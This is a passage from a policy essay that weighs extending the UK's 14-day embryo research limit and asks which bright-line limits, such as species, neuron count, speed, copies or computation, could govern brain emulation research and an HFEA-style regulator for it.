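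Using embryos to check models should also reduce the need for them over time. A few dozen well-studied embryos might be enough to show which models can be trusted. After that, a team would struggle to pass the necessity test for any question that a trusted model could answer. The HFEA could strengthen this safeguard by requiring teams to share their data on older embryos, so that a second laboratory does not use more embryos to learn the same thing.

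### Whether scientists promise too much

Anna Smajdor, the ethicist who doubts that the 14-day rule ever restricted anyone, is also sceptical of the benefits that the Nuffield Council cites. In the Science Media Centre's collection of responses, she recalls that scientists once promised that embryonic stem cells would cure many diseases. Those claims did much to win support for embryo research, but decades later they look exaggerated. She argues that the same scientists stand to gain most from a longer limit, while any benefit to patients is "profoundly speculative".

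Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, replies that the public already supports work on congenital conditions, stillbirth and miscarriage, and that scientists cannot do it properly without studying the stages at which these problems arise.

Smajdor's criticism is stronger for some of the promised benefits than for others. IVF often fails because the embryo does not implant. Implantation normally begins in the first week, so scientists can study it under the present limit. Higher success rates are therefore a poor reason for extending the limit to 30 days, except for pregnancies that fail in the third or fourth week. Fogarty's argument is much stronger for neural tube defects, because the tube forms and closes after day 14. But understanding a defect is only a step towards preventing it, and doctors did not need to watch a human neural tube close to show, through clinical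 trials, that folic acid prevents many of these defects.

Drug safety is a newer argument for extending the limit. According to pharmaphorum's *UK report calls for extension to embryo research time limit* (2026), companies now rely partly on animal embryos to test whether a medicine could harm a pregnancy, and these can fail to predict effects in humans. Older human embryos might give a better answer, but there are far too few of them for routine testing. Testing ten drugs at three doses, with ten embryos for each dose of each drug, would take 300 healthy embryos. Only 23.4% of embryos survived in the three-dimensional method that Chinese researchers published in 2020, so a company using it would have to start with nearly 1,300. British patients donated 675 embryos to research in 2019. It would be much more realistic to use embryos to check a stem cell model that could then screen thousands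 of drugs.

The research still has value. Niakan's project was expected to benefit patients only in the long term, but it produced a clear result about how human embryos differ from those of mice. A regulator can reasonably license research for what it would add to knowledge. It should be more suspicious when an applicant cites a disease to justify growing embryos to a later stage. The HFEA could ask such an applicant what result would bring a treatment closer, and whether an experiment that ended a week earlier could produce it.

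### Whether one extension leads to another

Many people who accept embryo research up to 14 days fear that a second extension would follow the first. They have good logical grounds, because the main arguments for 30 days are that scientists could learn something useful and that the embryo cannot feel anything, and both would still be true on day 35. The Warnock committee could at least appeal to individuation to justify 14 days, but no comparable change in the embryo's identity happens at day 30.

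Some advisers have already considered later limits. The HFEA's scientific committee discussed linking a new limit to later milestones, such as when women usually discover a pregnancy (five or six weeks) or when a scan can detect a heartbeat (six or seven). It also thought the best approach might be to raise the limit in small steps, through regulations, as the research developed. The Norwegian majority wanted exceptions beyond day 28, although no one had yet cultured an embryo to day 15. During a Lords debate on fertility law in June 2026, a peer proposed letting ministers extend the limit by regulation, according to Westminster Brief's *Fertility Treatment Regulation*.

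The history of the 1990 Act gives this fear some support. Since 1990, ministers and Parliament have added research purposes, allowed embryos that mix human and animal material, dropped the ban on editing genes and permitted a treatment for mitochondrial disease. They also tightened the law by banning the cloning of babies, but most changes to the research rules have loosened them.

Defenders of a new limit can reply that legislators made each of these decisions separately and openly, and could have voted against it. On this view, a limit requires people to stop and decide whether to go further, and nobody promised in 1990 that the decision would always be the same. Parliament kept the 14-day limit in 2008, though nobody had much reason to ask for a longer one then. Under both the HFEA's and the Nuffield Council's plans, another extension would need another Act, with the same long argument.

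There are also two possible grounds for resisting a further move. The first is that tissue is available after day 28, which would make it harder for a team to show that it needed living embryos. This obstacle is real but not permanent, because scientists want living embryos in order to watch development as it happens, which they cannot do with dead tissue. The second is sentience. Participants in the Nuffield Council's public dialogue called the ability to feel pain a red line, and one group of scientists and ethicists has proposed the equivalent of day 56 as a safe limit for embryo models. Anyone who relies only on sentience therefore has to explain why the limit should be 30 days and not 50.

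The risk of a slide depends heavily on who can change the limit. If each extension required a new Act, legislators could treat it as a serious decision. If ministers could add a few days at a time by regulation, each step would look too small to fight over, and the limit might reach day 50 without Parliament having debated whether it should. The HFEA's advisers had a sensible scientific reason for small steps, since nobody yet knows how far embryo culture will succeed. But the HFEA could take small steps within a fixed maximum, by licensing the first projects to day 18 or 20 and allowing later ones more time only if the embryos were still developing normally.

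Moving the limit would take away what some people had accepted, even if no further extension followed. The Bishop of Chelmsford told the Lords in the June debate that research between days 14 and 28 might bring therapeutic benefits. But the bishop believed that scientists should not go past 14 days, because individuation and identity matter to an embryo's moral status (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments*, 2026). A 30-day limit would not meet this objection, even with excellent safeguards. Supporters can only say that they give individuation less weight, or that the benefits outweigh it.

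### What surveys and dialogues can show

In a 2017 YouGov poll of 1,740 people for the BBC, 48% favoured extending the limit to 28 days and 19% favoured keeping it at 14. The remaining third gave some other answer or none. The gap between the two main answers is far too large to be a sampling accident, but the poll does not show that a majority wanted a change. It also shows only how people respond to a short question on a subject that most of them have probably never considered.

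In public dialogues, by contrast, participants spend many hours learning about a subject and discussing it, and organisers study the reasons they give. The Human Developmental Biology Initiative, a group of scientists who study early human development, ran a 70-person dialogue in 2023 with Sciencewise, a government-backed programme that funds such dialogues. The Progress Educational Trust cites it as evidence that the public is open to an extension, but it is better evidence of what might persuade or worry people once they understand the research. Even if organisers had chosen the 70 completely at random, a vote among them could have been wrong by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

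It also matters who organises a dialogue. Robin Lovell-Badge, a scientist at the Francis Crick Institute who strongly supports the 30-day proposal, co-chaired the group that oversaw the 2023 exercise, according to the Babraham Institute (2023). People who would like to do the research helped decide how to ask about it, though that does not mean that anyone steered the participants.

The Nuffield Council's own exercise was larger. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes two parts. In the first, 129 people from 21 groups joined discussions that a health charity and 15 community organisations helped to run. The participants included people researchers often fail to reach and people with relevant personal experience. The second was a citizens' summit of about 100 people, broadly similar to the British population, who met six times in February and March 2026. They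 heard from specialists in science, ethics, law, regulation and faith, and listened to dramatised scenes of possible futures. The organisers also planned to explain the alternatives to embryo research, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-Day Rule Public Dialogue Oversight Group Minutes* (2025).

The participants considered three options: keeping the limit, setting a new one, or deciding each case separately. The organisers did not ask them to vote, but they agreed on principles for any future review. Most participants wanted the law to contain a fixed limit but disagreed about where to put it. They also wanted research to have a clear justification or public benefit, strong and open oversight involving diverse people, and better information for donors. They thought the rules should respond to new science, especially any discovery about when an embryo first becomes able to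 feel.

Right To Life UK, an anti-abortion group, objects that nobody asked the summit to vote on abandoning the present limit. The objection is fair against anyone who uses the dialogue to argue that the public wants 30 days. The participants' support for a fixed limit counts against a purely case-by-case system, but it fits 14 days as well as 30. The working group chose 30 days on its own judgement. A vote of 100 people would not have settled the matter, since its margin of error would have been about ten percentage points, and newspapers would probably have reported it as a referendum. Still, a confidential vote before and after the sessions would have shown whether learning about the subject made people more or less willing to extend the limit, and would have helped to test Smajdor's suspicion that the public was swayed by the benefits it had heard scientists promise.

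Fogarty cites a more recent survey, which Ipsos carried out in 2026 with the Progress Educational Trust and the European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, as showing support for human embryo research. This is different from support for moving the limit, because someone can strongly support the research that British law has allowed since 1990 and want it to stop at 14 days.

The polls and dialogues suggest that a government could propose a longer limit without overwhelming public opposition. The ISSCR's condition of "broad public support" is harder to meet. Only one of these results directly measures support for a longer limit, and it comes from a nearly ten-year-old YouGov poll that asked about 28 days.

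### Choosing between the three options

The table compares the options in their simplest forms.

| | Keep 14 days | One new limit for every project | Case by case, with no overall maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | No human embryo research on weeks three and four | Research up to the new limit, whether or not a project needs that long | Any research that a committee considers worthwhile |
| Checking | Inspectors count the days | Inspectors count the days | Inspectors count the days to a different number for each project |
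| Public trust | Keeps the compromise of 1990 | Breaks it, but replaces it with another public limit | Depends on confidence in the committee |

If limits were set case by case, inspectors could still enforce them easily. Once a licence sets a limit of 19 days, an inspector can check the laboratory's records against that number as easily as against 14. The system would be weaker when the committee chooses the number, because applicants would have good scientific reasons for a few more days and nothing in the law would require the committee to refuse. The HFEA has recognised a version of this problem. When it asked for more discretion over new techniques, it suggested regular scrutiny by Parliament so that people would not think it was "writing its own rules".

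A single new limit avoids that but gives some teams more time than they need. A scientist studying the streak could keep embryos for another ten days just because the law allowed it. Both the HFEA and the Nuffield Council deal with this by combining a fixed maximum with a shorter limit for each project. This seems better than either simple alternative to the present rule. Parliament would set the maximum, and the committee could only shorten it. The system would also need few extra staff, since Britain has only about 18 licensed projects and most would probably never apply to go past day 14.

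The choice between it and the 14-day limit is closer. Someone who thinks that individuation matters morally has good reason to keep the present limit, and better culture methods would not change that. For everyone else, the main doubt is whether the embryos would be healthy enough for scientists to learn anything from them. Because legislation takes years, Parliament could pass the law before that was certain, as long as the HFEA refused a team a licence to go past day 14 until it had shown that its embryos were developing normally up to that point.

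The HFEA would have to change its practice to do this. Its Licence Committee set feasibility aside in Niakan's case, which was defensible for a seven-day experiment with a plan to stop early. If the committee did the same with the first applications to study embryos in their third week of development, laboratories could use up hundreds of scarce embryos on experiments with little chance of working.

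## Choosing a bright line for brain emulation research

A bright line is a limit that anyone can apply without weighing the circumstances. The 14-day rule worked as one for four reasons. An outside inspector can check it just by counting days from a date in the laboratory's records. Embryos develop at their own pace, so a team with more money cannot get one to day 14 any sooner. In 1990 the limit was well beyond what laboratories could do, so scientists gave up little by accepting it. The limit also falls before an embryo has a nervous system, a feature that worries many people, so the embryo cannot feel pain.

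Unlike an embryo, a brain emulation has all its neurons from the moment someone switches it on, so it has no early stage when it is safely too young to feel anything. The research, however, progresses from small brains to large ones and from crude models to detailed ones. A regulator who wants to set a limit ahead of current work has to start with what researchers can already do.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

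Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons. By late 2025, researchers had complete maps of this kind only for worms and flies. The table uses their figures.

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped down to individual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | The whole nervous system, in about ten worms |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished |
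| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | A female's brain, and a male's brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about 0.00007% of the brain |

Researchers had released the map of the male fly's nervous system by late 2025. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) announced its formal publication on 3 September 2026. The map covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, calls the nerve cord's inclusion a potential game changer because researchers can now connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

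A whole mouse brain is much harder. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of it. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging the whole brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. The imaging would cost $200–300 million. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of the neurons would cost another $7–21 billion.

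The second figure may already be out of date. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer software makes far fewer tracing errors, and that for samples of about a cubic millimetre, correction now costs roughly as much as imaging. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total cost would fall from at least $7.2 billion to between $400 million and $600 million. The human brain has more than 1,000 times as many neurons as the mouse's. Researchers have imaged one cubic millimetre of it, in which software found about 16,000 cells. The first release included only 104 cells that people had fully checked.

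### What the models reproduce

The best-known model of a whole fly brain, published in 2024, is simple. Its makers gave every neuron the same electrical properties, based the strength of each link on the number of connections in the map, and adjusted only one number, which applied to the entire brain. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model got 91% of 164 predictions right when its makers compared them with experiments on real flies.

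Most of those predictions concerned feeding and grooming, whose circuits biologists already understood well. The model had no body, its neurons stayed silent unless someone stimulated them, and it could not learn. In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a fly brain model walking and grooming in a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that this fly cannot form a memory. It also gives the fly's accuracy as 91%, but that appears to be the score of the earlier model without a body.

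Within days of the male map's formal publication, people posted videos of fly brains playing video games and controlling a robot. Mineault looked at the code where he could find it and concluded that most of the demonstrations did not show a full loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that the fly had learned only one track and made little use of what it could see. Other projects added so much trained software that the map hardly mattered.

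An experiment at the University of Washington shows that lifelike behaviour can be misleading. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked like a real one. They call the result "biologically meaningless" because worms have no legs and the trained network had learned to compensate.

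Part of the problem is that a connectome records how many connections two neurons share but not, as Mineault explains, how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Researchers could estimate these properties by recording the living brain, but nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons at once. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the closest attempts cover about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons.

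They nevertheless think that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million neurons could be possible within a decade, for a few hundred million dollars. Human emulation is much further away. One team has run a network of 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, but it based the wiring on averages from brain scans, so the model does not copy the connections in any one person's brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time.

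### Nine possible limits

The table compares nine kinds of limit, with an example figure where one is needed. Some mainly address suffering in the emulated mind, and others mainly the risk that emulation will help developers build the AI that a pause forbids.

| Possible limit | Harm it mainly addresses | Can outsiders check it? | Is it ahead of current work? | Does it stop short of feeling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
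| Species: no whole mammal brains | Suffering | Yes, during scanning | Yes | Only if flies and fish cannot feel |
| Size: one million neurons | Suffering | Yes, from the model's files | For mapped brains | Only if flies and fish cannot feel |
| Share: 1% of a human brain | Suffering | Yes, from the model's files | For mapped brains | No, it allows whole mice |
| Running time: 14 simulated days | Suffering | Only from software logs | For mammals | No |
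| Speed: no faster than life | Both | From logs and chip use | For mammals | No |
| Copies: one at a time | Both | For human emulations | For mammals | No |
| Body and senses: none | Suffering | With difficulty | No | Unclear |
| Computation: 10²⁵ operations | Help to AI developers | Yes, on monitored chips | For human emulations | No |
| Signs of sentience: stop if any appear | Suffering | No | Nobody knows | No |

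Only the speed limit would hold an experiment to a natural pace. Under the other limits, a team could reach the threshold sooner by buying more equipment or writing better software.

### Which brain, and how much of it

A ban on emulating whole mammal brains would be easy to explain. It would also be fairly easy to check, because somebody has to obtain the brain, slice it and run a room full of microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, or a million terabytes. The finished model needs only one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Inspectors would need to catch a breach during the scanning, since a finished model would be much easier to hide.

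How soon someone finishes scanning a mouse brain depends largely on how many microscopes they use. Zanichelli and colleagues think that 40 to 50 advanced microscopes could image the brain in five years, so 500 could do it in about six months. Access to the technology is also spreading. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports on a project to make it available to more biologists. A limit that looks distant could come within reach suddenly, as the 14-day limit did for embryo culture in 2016.

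It may also be unclear what species a model belongs to. The Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate the cortex in detail, built a 4.2-million-neuron model of part of a rat's brain and filled gaps in the data with measurements from mice. The fly that walks with a worm's nervous system is even harder to classify. Brains can also differ greatly within one species. An adult zebrafish has about 100 times as many neurons as a larva.

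A limit on the number of neurons avoids these questions. A cap of one million would allow emulations of a fly, a zebrafish larva or, narrowly, a honeybee, which has about 950,000 neurons. It would block those of an adult zebrafish or a mouse. But if the cap covered every kind of model, it would also have banned the 86-billion-neuron network, which copies no particular brain. If it covered only models based on a real brain's wiring, lawyers would have to decide how closely a model must follow that wiring, and this sort of definition can fail quickly, as it did in embryo law.

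The number of neurons is also a poor guide to what a brain can do. Only about 8.6 million of a mouse's 70 million neurons are in the neocortex, the outer layer that deals with perception and decisions. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. A cap of 10 million neurons would block emulation of a whole mouse brain but allow emulation of its entire neocortex.

A limit set as a share of the human brain might mean more to the public than a number of neurons, but it has similar problems. In a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared animals by their synapses, the connections between neurons. They put a mouse at 0.1% of the human total, a rat at 0.26%, a cat at 3% and a macaque monkey at 14%. A limit of 1% would therefore allow a whole rat brain. The largest piece of human brain tissue mapped so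 far would have to be about 14,000 times as large to reach that limit. The law would also have to specify what to measure, because the cerebellum contains 80% of the human brain's neurons but only 10% of its volume.

None of these limits has the safety margin of the embryo rule. Even the smallest brains they allow have working neurons, and people disagree about whether insects feel anything. Mineault says flatly that today's virtual fly brains are not conscious. He is probably right about such crude models, but the same confidence would be harder to justify for an accurate emulation of a fly.

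These limits also do little to keep useful methods from AI developers, who might learn as much from a small patch of cortex as from a whole brain.

### Running time, speed and copies

If the law let an emulation run for 14 simulated days, one running at 1,000 times normal speed would reach the limit in about 20 minutes. At the speed of the 86-billion-neuron network, it would take between two and a half and four and a half years.

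A limit of 14 calendar days would have a different problem, because an emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through about 38 years before anyone had to stop it.

The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration. Nothing close to human scale runs that fast, and Zanichelli and colleagues think that memory and the speed of data transfer between chips now limit large models more than processing power does. But small brains need far less hardware, and a law that might last for decades should not depend on computers staying slow.

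Capping emulations at the speed of real life would let inspectors use a calendar again to check a time limit. An emulation first switched on at noon on 1 June could not have lived through more than 14 days by noon on 15 June, whatever the software logs showed. Inspectors would still have to confirm the speed, perhaps by comparing the amount of computation the chips had done with the amount the model requires. The cap would also reduce the danger to an AI pause, because an emulated scientist running at 1,000 times normal speed could do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

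Copying an emulation is another way round a time limit. If a laboratory ran 1,000 copies for 13 days each, every copy would stay within a 14-day limit, but together they would run for about 36 years. A laboratory with room for only one could save the emulation at the start, run it for 13 days, then restore the saved version and repeat the process, up to 28 times a year at normal speed. British law pauses an embryo's count while it is frozen, but a thawed embryo carries on from the age it had reached, whereas a restored emulation returns to the state in which it was saved.

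The law could deal with this by applying the 14-day limit to the total running time of everything made from the same scan. A thousand copies would then get about 20 minutes each. This is the cautious choice, and it removes the incentive to start a new run to get another 14 days, though some people might object that 1,000 brief unpleasant experiences are not as bad as one that lasts for years.

The number of copies would be easiest to check for human emulations, since each would need thousands of chips. A fly model fits on one chip, so anyone could run 16 on a cluster small enough to escape the monitoring in MIRI's draft agreement. Nobody can withdraw a map of the fly brain that is already public.

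An embryo can't feel pain in its first 14 days, so research that keeps to the 14-day rule can't cause it pain. Limits on an emulation's running time, speed and number of copies would reduce the total possible suffering but not rule it out, even if perfectly enforced, because an emulated mouse that can feel pain could feel it in the first second.

### Bodies, senses and learning

A ban on giving emulations a body or senses might prevent pain, but it could increase suffering by causing other kinds of distress. According to the roadmap, pain in an emulation would normally begin with simulated receptors in a simulated body, which a team could leave out. But a human emulation with nothing to see, hear or touch might be in a terrible state, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought that even a basic virtual world could feel confining.

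The ban would also come too late for flies and would be hard to enforce. When Sandberg and Bostrom wrote, an ordinary workstation could already run a detailed model of a moving human skeleton, so simulating a body would add little to the computing power that inspectors could see. The ban would also deprive scientists of one of their main tests of accuracy. A narrower rule against simulating pain signals would hinder research much less.

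Another possibility is to allow only emulations that cannot learn. Long-term memory depends on changes in the strength of the connections between neurons. An inspector could compare the saved connection strengths before and after a run, and if they were identical, the emulation would have stored no lasting memories. Most existing fly models would already comply. This limit would address the danger to an AI pause more directly than a limit on size, because a model that cannot change its connections cannot train itself to become more capable.

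It would do much less about suffering, since people with severe amnesia can still be in pain. It might be cruel to a human emulation. The Future of Humanity Institute's roadmap suggests that a brain without these changes would resemble "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories. The restriction would also rule out studies of learning and memory.

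### Total computation

A limit on computation looks attractive during an AI pause because officials would already be monitoring large clusters of chips. Unlike limits on time and speed, a single limit on total operations can also cover any combination of speed and copies, because each copy needs the same number of operations per simulated second, however fast it runs.

The weakness of a cap on computing operations is that nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the operations required to emulate a human brain at several levels of detail. The table shows how much simulated time a cap of 10²⁵ operations would allow at each level. That cap is ten times the threshold above which MIRI's draft agreement would ban AI training.

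| What the model represents | Operations per simulated second | Simulated time before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 317 years |
| Each neuron as a simple unit that fires | 10¹⁸ | 116 days |
| Electrical activity in each part of every neuron | 10²² | 17 minutes |
| The chemicals involved in a cell's metabolism as well | 10²⁵ | 1 second |
| The positions and states of proteins as well | 10³⁰ | 10 millionths of a second |

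At normal speed, a human emulation might reach the cap in 116 days or in 17 minutes, depending on which of two fairly plausible models turned out to be good enough. The cap would push teams towards less detailed models, which could run for longer before reaching it, whether or not those models could still suffer.

The same cap would barely restrict emulations of small animals. If computation scales with the number of synapses, emulating a mouse brain takes a thousandth of the operations needed for a human brain. A mouse emulation using simple firing neurons could run for 317 years under the cap, which is well over 100 mouse lifetimes.

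Better algorithms would steadily weaken the limit. The roadmap estimates that the traditional way of modelling a neuron's body, which follows the flow of electricity through its membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond. A simplified mathematical method from 2003 takes 13 and still reproduces the main patterns of firing. If a similar reduction were possible for a whole brain, the same cap would give the team with 17 minutes about 26 hours.

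If programmers halved the necessary operations every year, a cap that allowed 116 days at first would allow more than 300 years a decade later, without any change in the law. A regulator could keep lowering the cap, but it would need to know the most efficient method available, and laboratories would have a reason to keep their improvements secret.

The 14-day rule allows the same amount of embryo development as it did in 1990. Laboratories have since become much better at growing embryos, which has brought researchers closer to the limit, but this has not made human embryos develop any faster.

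### Signs of sentience

People who worry about suffering might prefer a rule that stops an experiment as soon as the emulation shows signs of feeling. Such a rule would avoid arbitrary numbers, but inspectors would have no agreed test for feeling. Behaviour is weak evidence, as Tuthill's walking hybrid shows. An emulated mouse that pulled its tail away from a pinch might feel pain, or its makers might have trained the software to move like a mouse. A mouse that did nothing might still be in pain but lack a working connection to its muscles.

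Comparing an emulation's brain activity with a living animal's would give better evidence than its ability to walk, because training a model to walk does not give it realistic brain activity. But an accurate emulation should match the animal's activity whether or not software can feel, so even a perfect match could not show whether the emulation feels anything.

Stopping at the first sign of pain is also the wrong timing, because an emulation might begin to suffer before it shows any sign. The 14-day rule, by contrast, stops research a few days before a nervous system starts to form. A duty to stop at the first sign of pain would still be worth having as a backup to an earlier limit. It would matter most for species that the law had treated as unable to feel, because the earlier limit might be in the wrong place for them.

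### Why one number is not enough

An embryo's age, size and complexity increase together. A single age limit can therefore restrict all three, so Parliament did not need to regulate how many cells an embryo had or how fast it grew. But engineers can change an emulation's size, speed, running time and number of copies separately. If the law limits only one of these, a team can increase the others.

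One mouse emulation made of simple firing neurons, running at normal speed for 14 days, would comply with the example limits on time, speed, copies and share of a human brain. It would use about one eight-thousandth of the computation cap. But it would still be a complete mammal brain, and it could be in pain the whole time. An emulated patch of human cortex with 900,000 neurons would satisfy the limit on size, but a team could run thousands of copies at high speed to search for a learning rule that AI developers could use.

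A law could ban scans of whole mammal brains, forbid emulations from running faster than a living brain, and cap the total running time of all copies made from the same scan. Inspectors could check the first limit during scanning, and the speed limit would help them check the total running time. A committee would still have to judge what a project might reveal to AI developers, because none of these limits measures that.

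The drawback of setting several limits is that Parliament would have to agree on all of them, and critics could call each one arbitrary. If legislators would accept only one, the ban on scanning whole mammal brains seems the best choice. Outsiders could check compliance, current work has not reached the limit, and many people find it easier to believe that a fly feels nothing than to believe the same of a mouse. But the ban would do almost nothing to stop AI developers from studying existing maps of the fly brain or of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex.

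## What a licensing body for emulation could copy from the HFEA

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for an HFEA-style regulator of brain emulation. The closest proposal is a licensing scheme for any work that might create software that can feel. Others want to ban such work, give emulated animals the same protection as living ones, or set up a new Warnock committee for AI as a whole.

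### Protecting emulated animals

In a talk described in IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg called for "virtual lab animal ethics". He suggested that an experiment too painful to do on a living animal may also be too painful to do on an emulated one.

Human emulations raise further questions, some of which Gizmodo discussed in its report on another talk by Sandberg. An emulation might have a right to run at normal speed, so that it could talk to people outside the computer. Somebody would have to decide who owned a brain scan and how to prevent illegal copying.

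Some enthusiasts for emulation also want rules. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) suggests that an accurate insect emulation might well be conscious. It warns that people could easily dismiss a human emulation as nonhuman and subject it to experiments that make it suffer.

### A ban until 2050, or a licence

In *Artificial Suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness, which would stop much emulation research. He fears that a few million people at most could bring about conscious machines that outnumber humanity, and that many of those machines might suffer. Scientists have no good theory of consciousness, or of what suffering would be in a machine, so he thinks nobody can calculate the risk. Governments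 could lift the ban early or extend it as research into suffering progressed, though he admits that this research might itself produce the first machine that suffers.

The wording of Metzinger's ban covers any method of making a conscious machine, including emulation. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that his argument rests on a category error. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, takes the danger seriously but objects to the word "knowingly" in the ban. Most AI researchers do not believe that their software might feel anything, so the ban would not apply to them even if they were being reckless.

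Birch, also a philosopher, thinks a ban deserves discussion but leans towards licensing. His scheme depends on the "sentience candidate", a system for which the evidence of feeling is strong enough that ignoring it would be irresponsible, and detailed enough to help people design precautions. He counts adult insects, fish and mice as candidates, but not yet roundworms. He would also count a complete neuron-by-neuron emulation of one of these animals, if it reproduced the behaviour that made the living animal a candidate.

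Any company trying to create an artificial sentience candidate, or running even a small risk of creating one, would need a licence. To get it, the company would have to sign up to a code of practice and, if no code existed, pay for one. Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require:

- a written case that the benefits may justify the risks
- a review of that case by an independent panel
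- immediate publication of any behaviour that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal
- openness about how many possibly sentient systems the work produces, and of what kind

Birch's proposal addresses emulation directly, but it is modelled on the British rules for animal research. Those rules weigh the harm of each experiment against its benefits, whereas embryo law adds a limit that no benefit can override. An emulation regulator could set a fixed limit on what anyone may build, then weigh the harm and benefits of each experiment within that limit.

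### Warnock as a model for AI

Verity Harding, who used to run policy at Google DeepMind, devotes a chapter of *AI Needs You* (2024) to IVF and the Warnock committee. The interview summary in the BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* credits Britain's success with IVF to "depoliticizing the technology".

The Conservative peer Baroness Harding of Winscombe also used the Warnock report as an example in the House of Lords, praising it on 8 January 2026 for settling what "ought to be" done (Parallel Parliament, *AI Systems*, 2026). On 26 January she asked the government to consider a similar commission on superintelligence. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the AI Security Institute already studies the implications of AI, and did not commit to a commission (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026).

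In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review of Verity Harding's book and two others, the law professor Simon Chesterman (2025) doubts that the example transfers so easily. He points out that fertility treatment has an unusually clear goal, giving infertile families a child, so people could agree more easily on what lay beyond it. AI has no single goal of this kind. Emulation falls somewhere in between. Most people would accept testing a treatment for epilepsy, but some advocates of emulation during an AI pause want it to produce people cleverer than anyone alive, which might be much less popular than helping infertile families have children.

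### Guidance on living brain tissue

Britain is setting up a group for a neighbouring field, research on neural organoids, which are small structures grown from human stem cells that mimic parts of the developing brain. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed*, published on 29 October 2026, the alliance includes the Human Tissue Authority, the Health Research Authority and the unit that regulates animal experiments.

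The alliance will write guidance and will not issue licences. It plans to consider organoids combined with computers, but its work would probably not cover an emulation that ran only on chips, because that would contain no organoid. Its attempt to agree on what sentience means in an organoid could still help an emulation regulator, which would face the same question with even less biological evidence.

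### Scans, brains and computers in place of embryos

The HFEA can track research embryos partly because nearly all of them come from licensed clinics. An emulation team needs a brain, a scan of it and a computer to run the model, and a regulator could try to control each of these.

Controlling the supply of brains would do little to restrict animal emulation, because mice are easy to obtain. Human brains are much scarcer, and a regulator could require each donor to consent to a named project, as embryo donors do. But embryo donors can withdraw consent until researchers use the embryo, while a brain donor would be dead before scanning began. Unlike an embryo, the emulation might itself object, and the law would have to specify whether that counted as withdrawing consent.

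Scanning is easier to control, because a mouse brain would occupy dozens of microscopes for years. However, an embryo normally supports only one experiment, while any number of teams can run a working model built from one scan. A regulator would therefore need to license scanning and keep a register of everyone who held a copy of a scan or model. This could work for mice and humans if it began before anyone had scanned a whole brain of either species, but it is too late for the fruit fly, whose whole brain has already been scanned.

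Computers are the only one of the three that every emulation run needs. Officials enforcing an AI pause could bar unlicensed emulations from monitored clusters. That would cover emulations of humans but not of flies.

### One project, and somebody to answer for it

An emulation regulator could license one project at a time, as the HFEA does. But emulation teams often change their software, so a licence that named each technique would need frequent amendments. A better licence would specify the scan, the purpose and whether the emulation may learn, and would cap its running time, speed and number of copies. The team could rewrite its code freely within those terms.

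In a paper on new scientific developments, the HFEA (2022) proposed that the 1990 Act should set out principles and let the regulator specify which techniques it can license. Otherwise, a treatment that the Act does not mention may have to wait for Parliament to amend it. Emulation will probably change faster than fertility treatment, so the case for this approach is stronger for emulation, as long as Parliament still sets the outer limits.

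The role of "person responsible" is the easiest of the HFEA's tools to copy. But emulation work might be split between a laboratory that scans the brain, a company that traces the neurons, a university that builds the model and a commercial data centre that runs it. Each organisation would need its own person responsible, and the licence would have to state who was in charge at each handover.

Giving one person so much control is also risky. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares a human emulation to a very small child because both depend on somebody else to survive. Anyone with access to the computer could alter or erase the emulation, and unlike a child, it might never outgrow this dependence. He argues that a person is less vulnerable if several independent people can provide what that person needs. A regulator could apply this by requiring two people from different organisations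 to approve any change to a human emulation's mind or any decision to switch it off.

### Whether a smaller brain would do

The HFEA's necessity test would carry over well. Reviewers could ask whether a fly would do instead of a mouse, or a small patch of cortex instead of the whole cortex. They could also ask whether a cruder model would be enough, an option with no close equivalent in embryo research.

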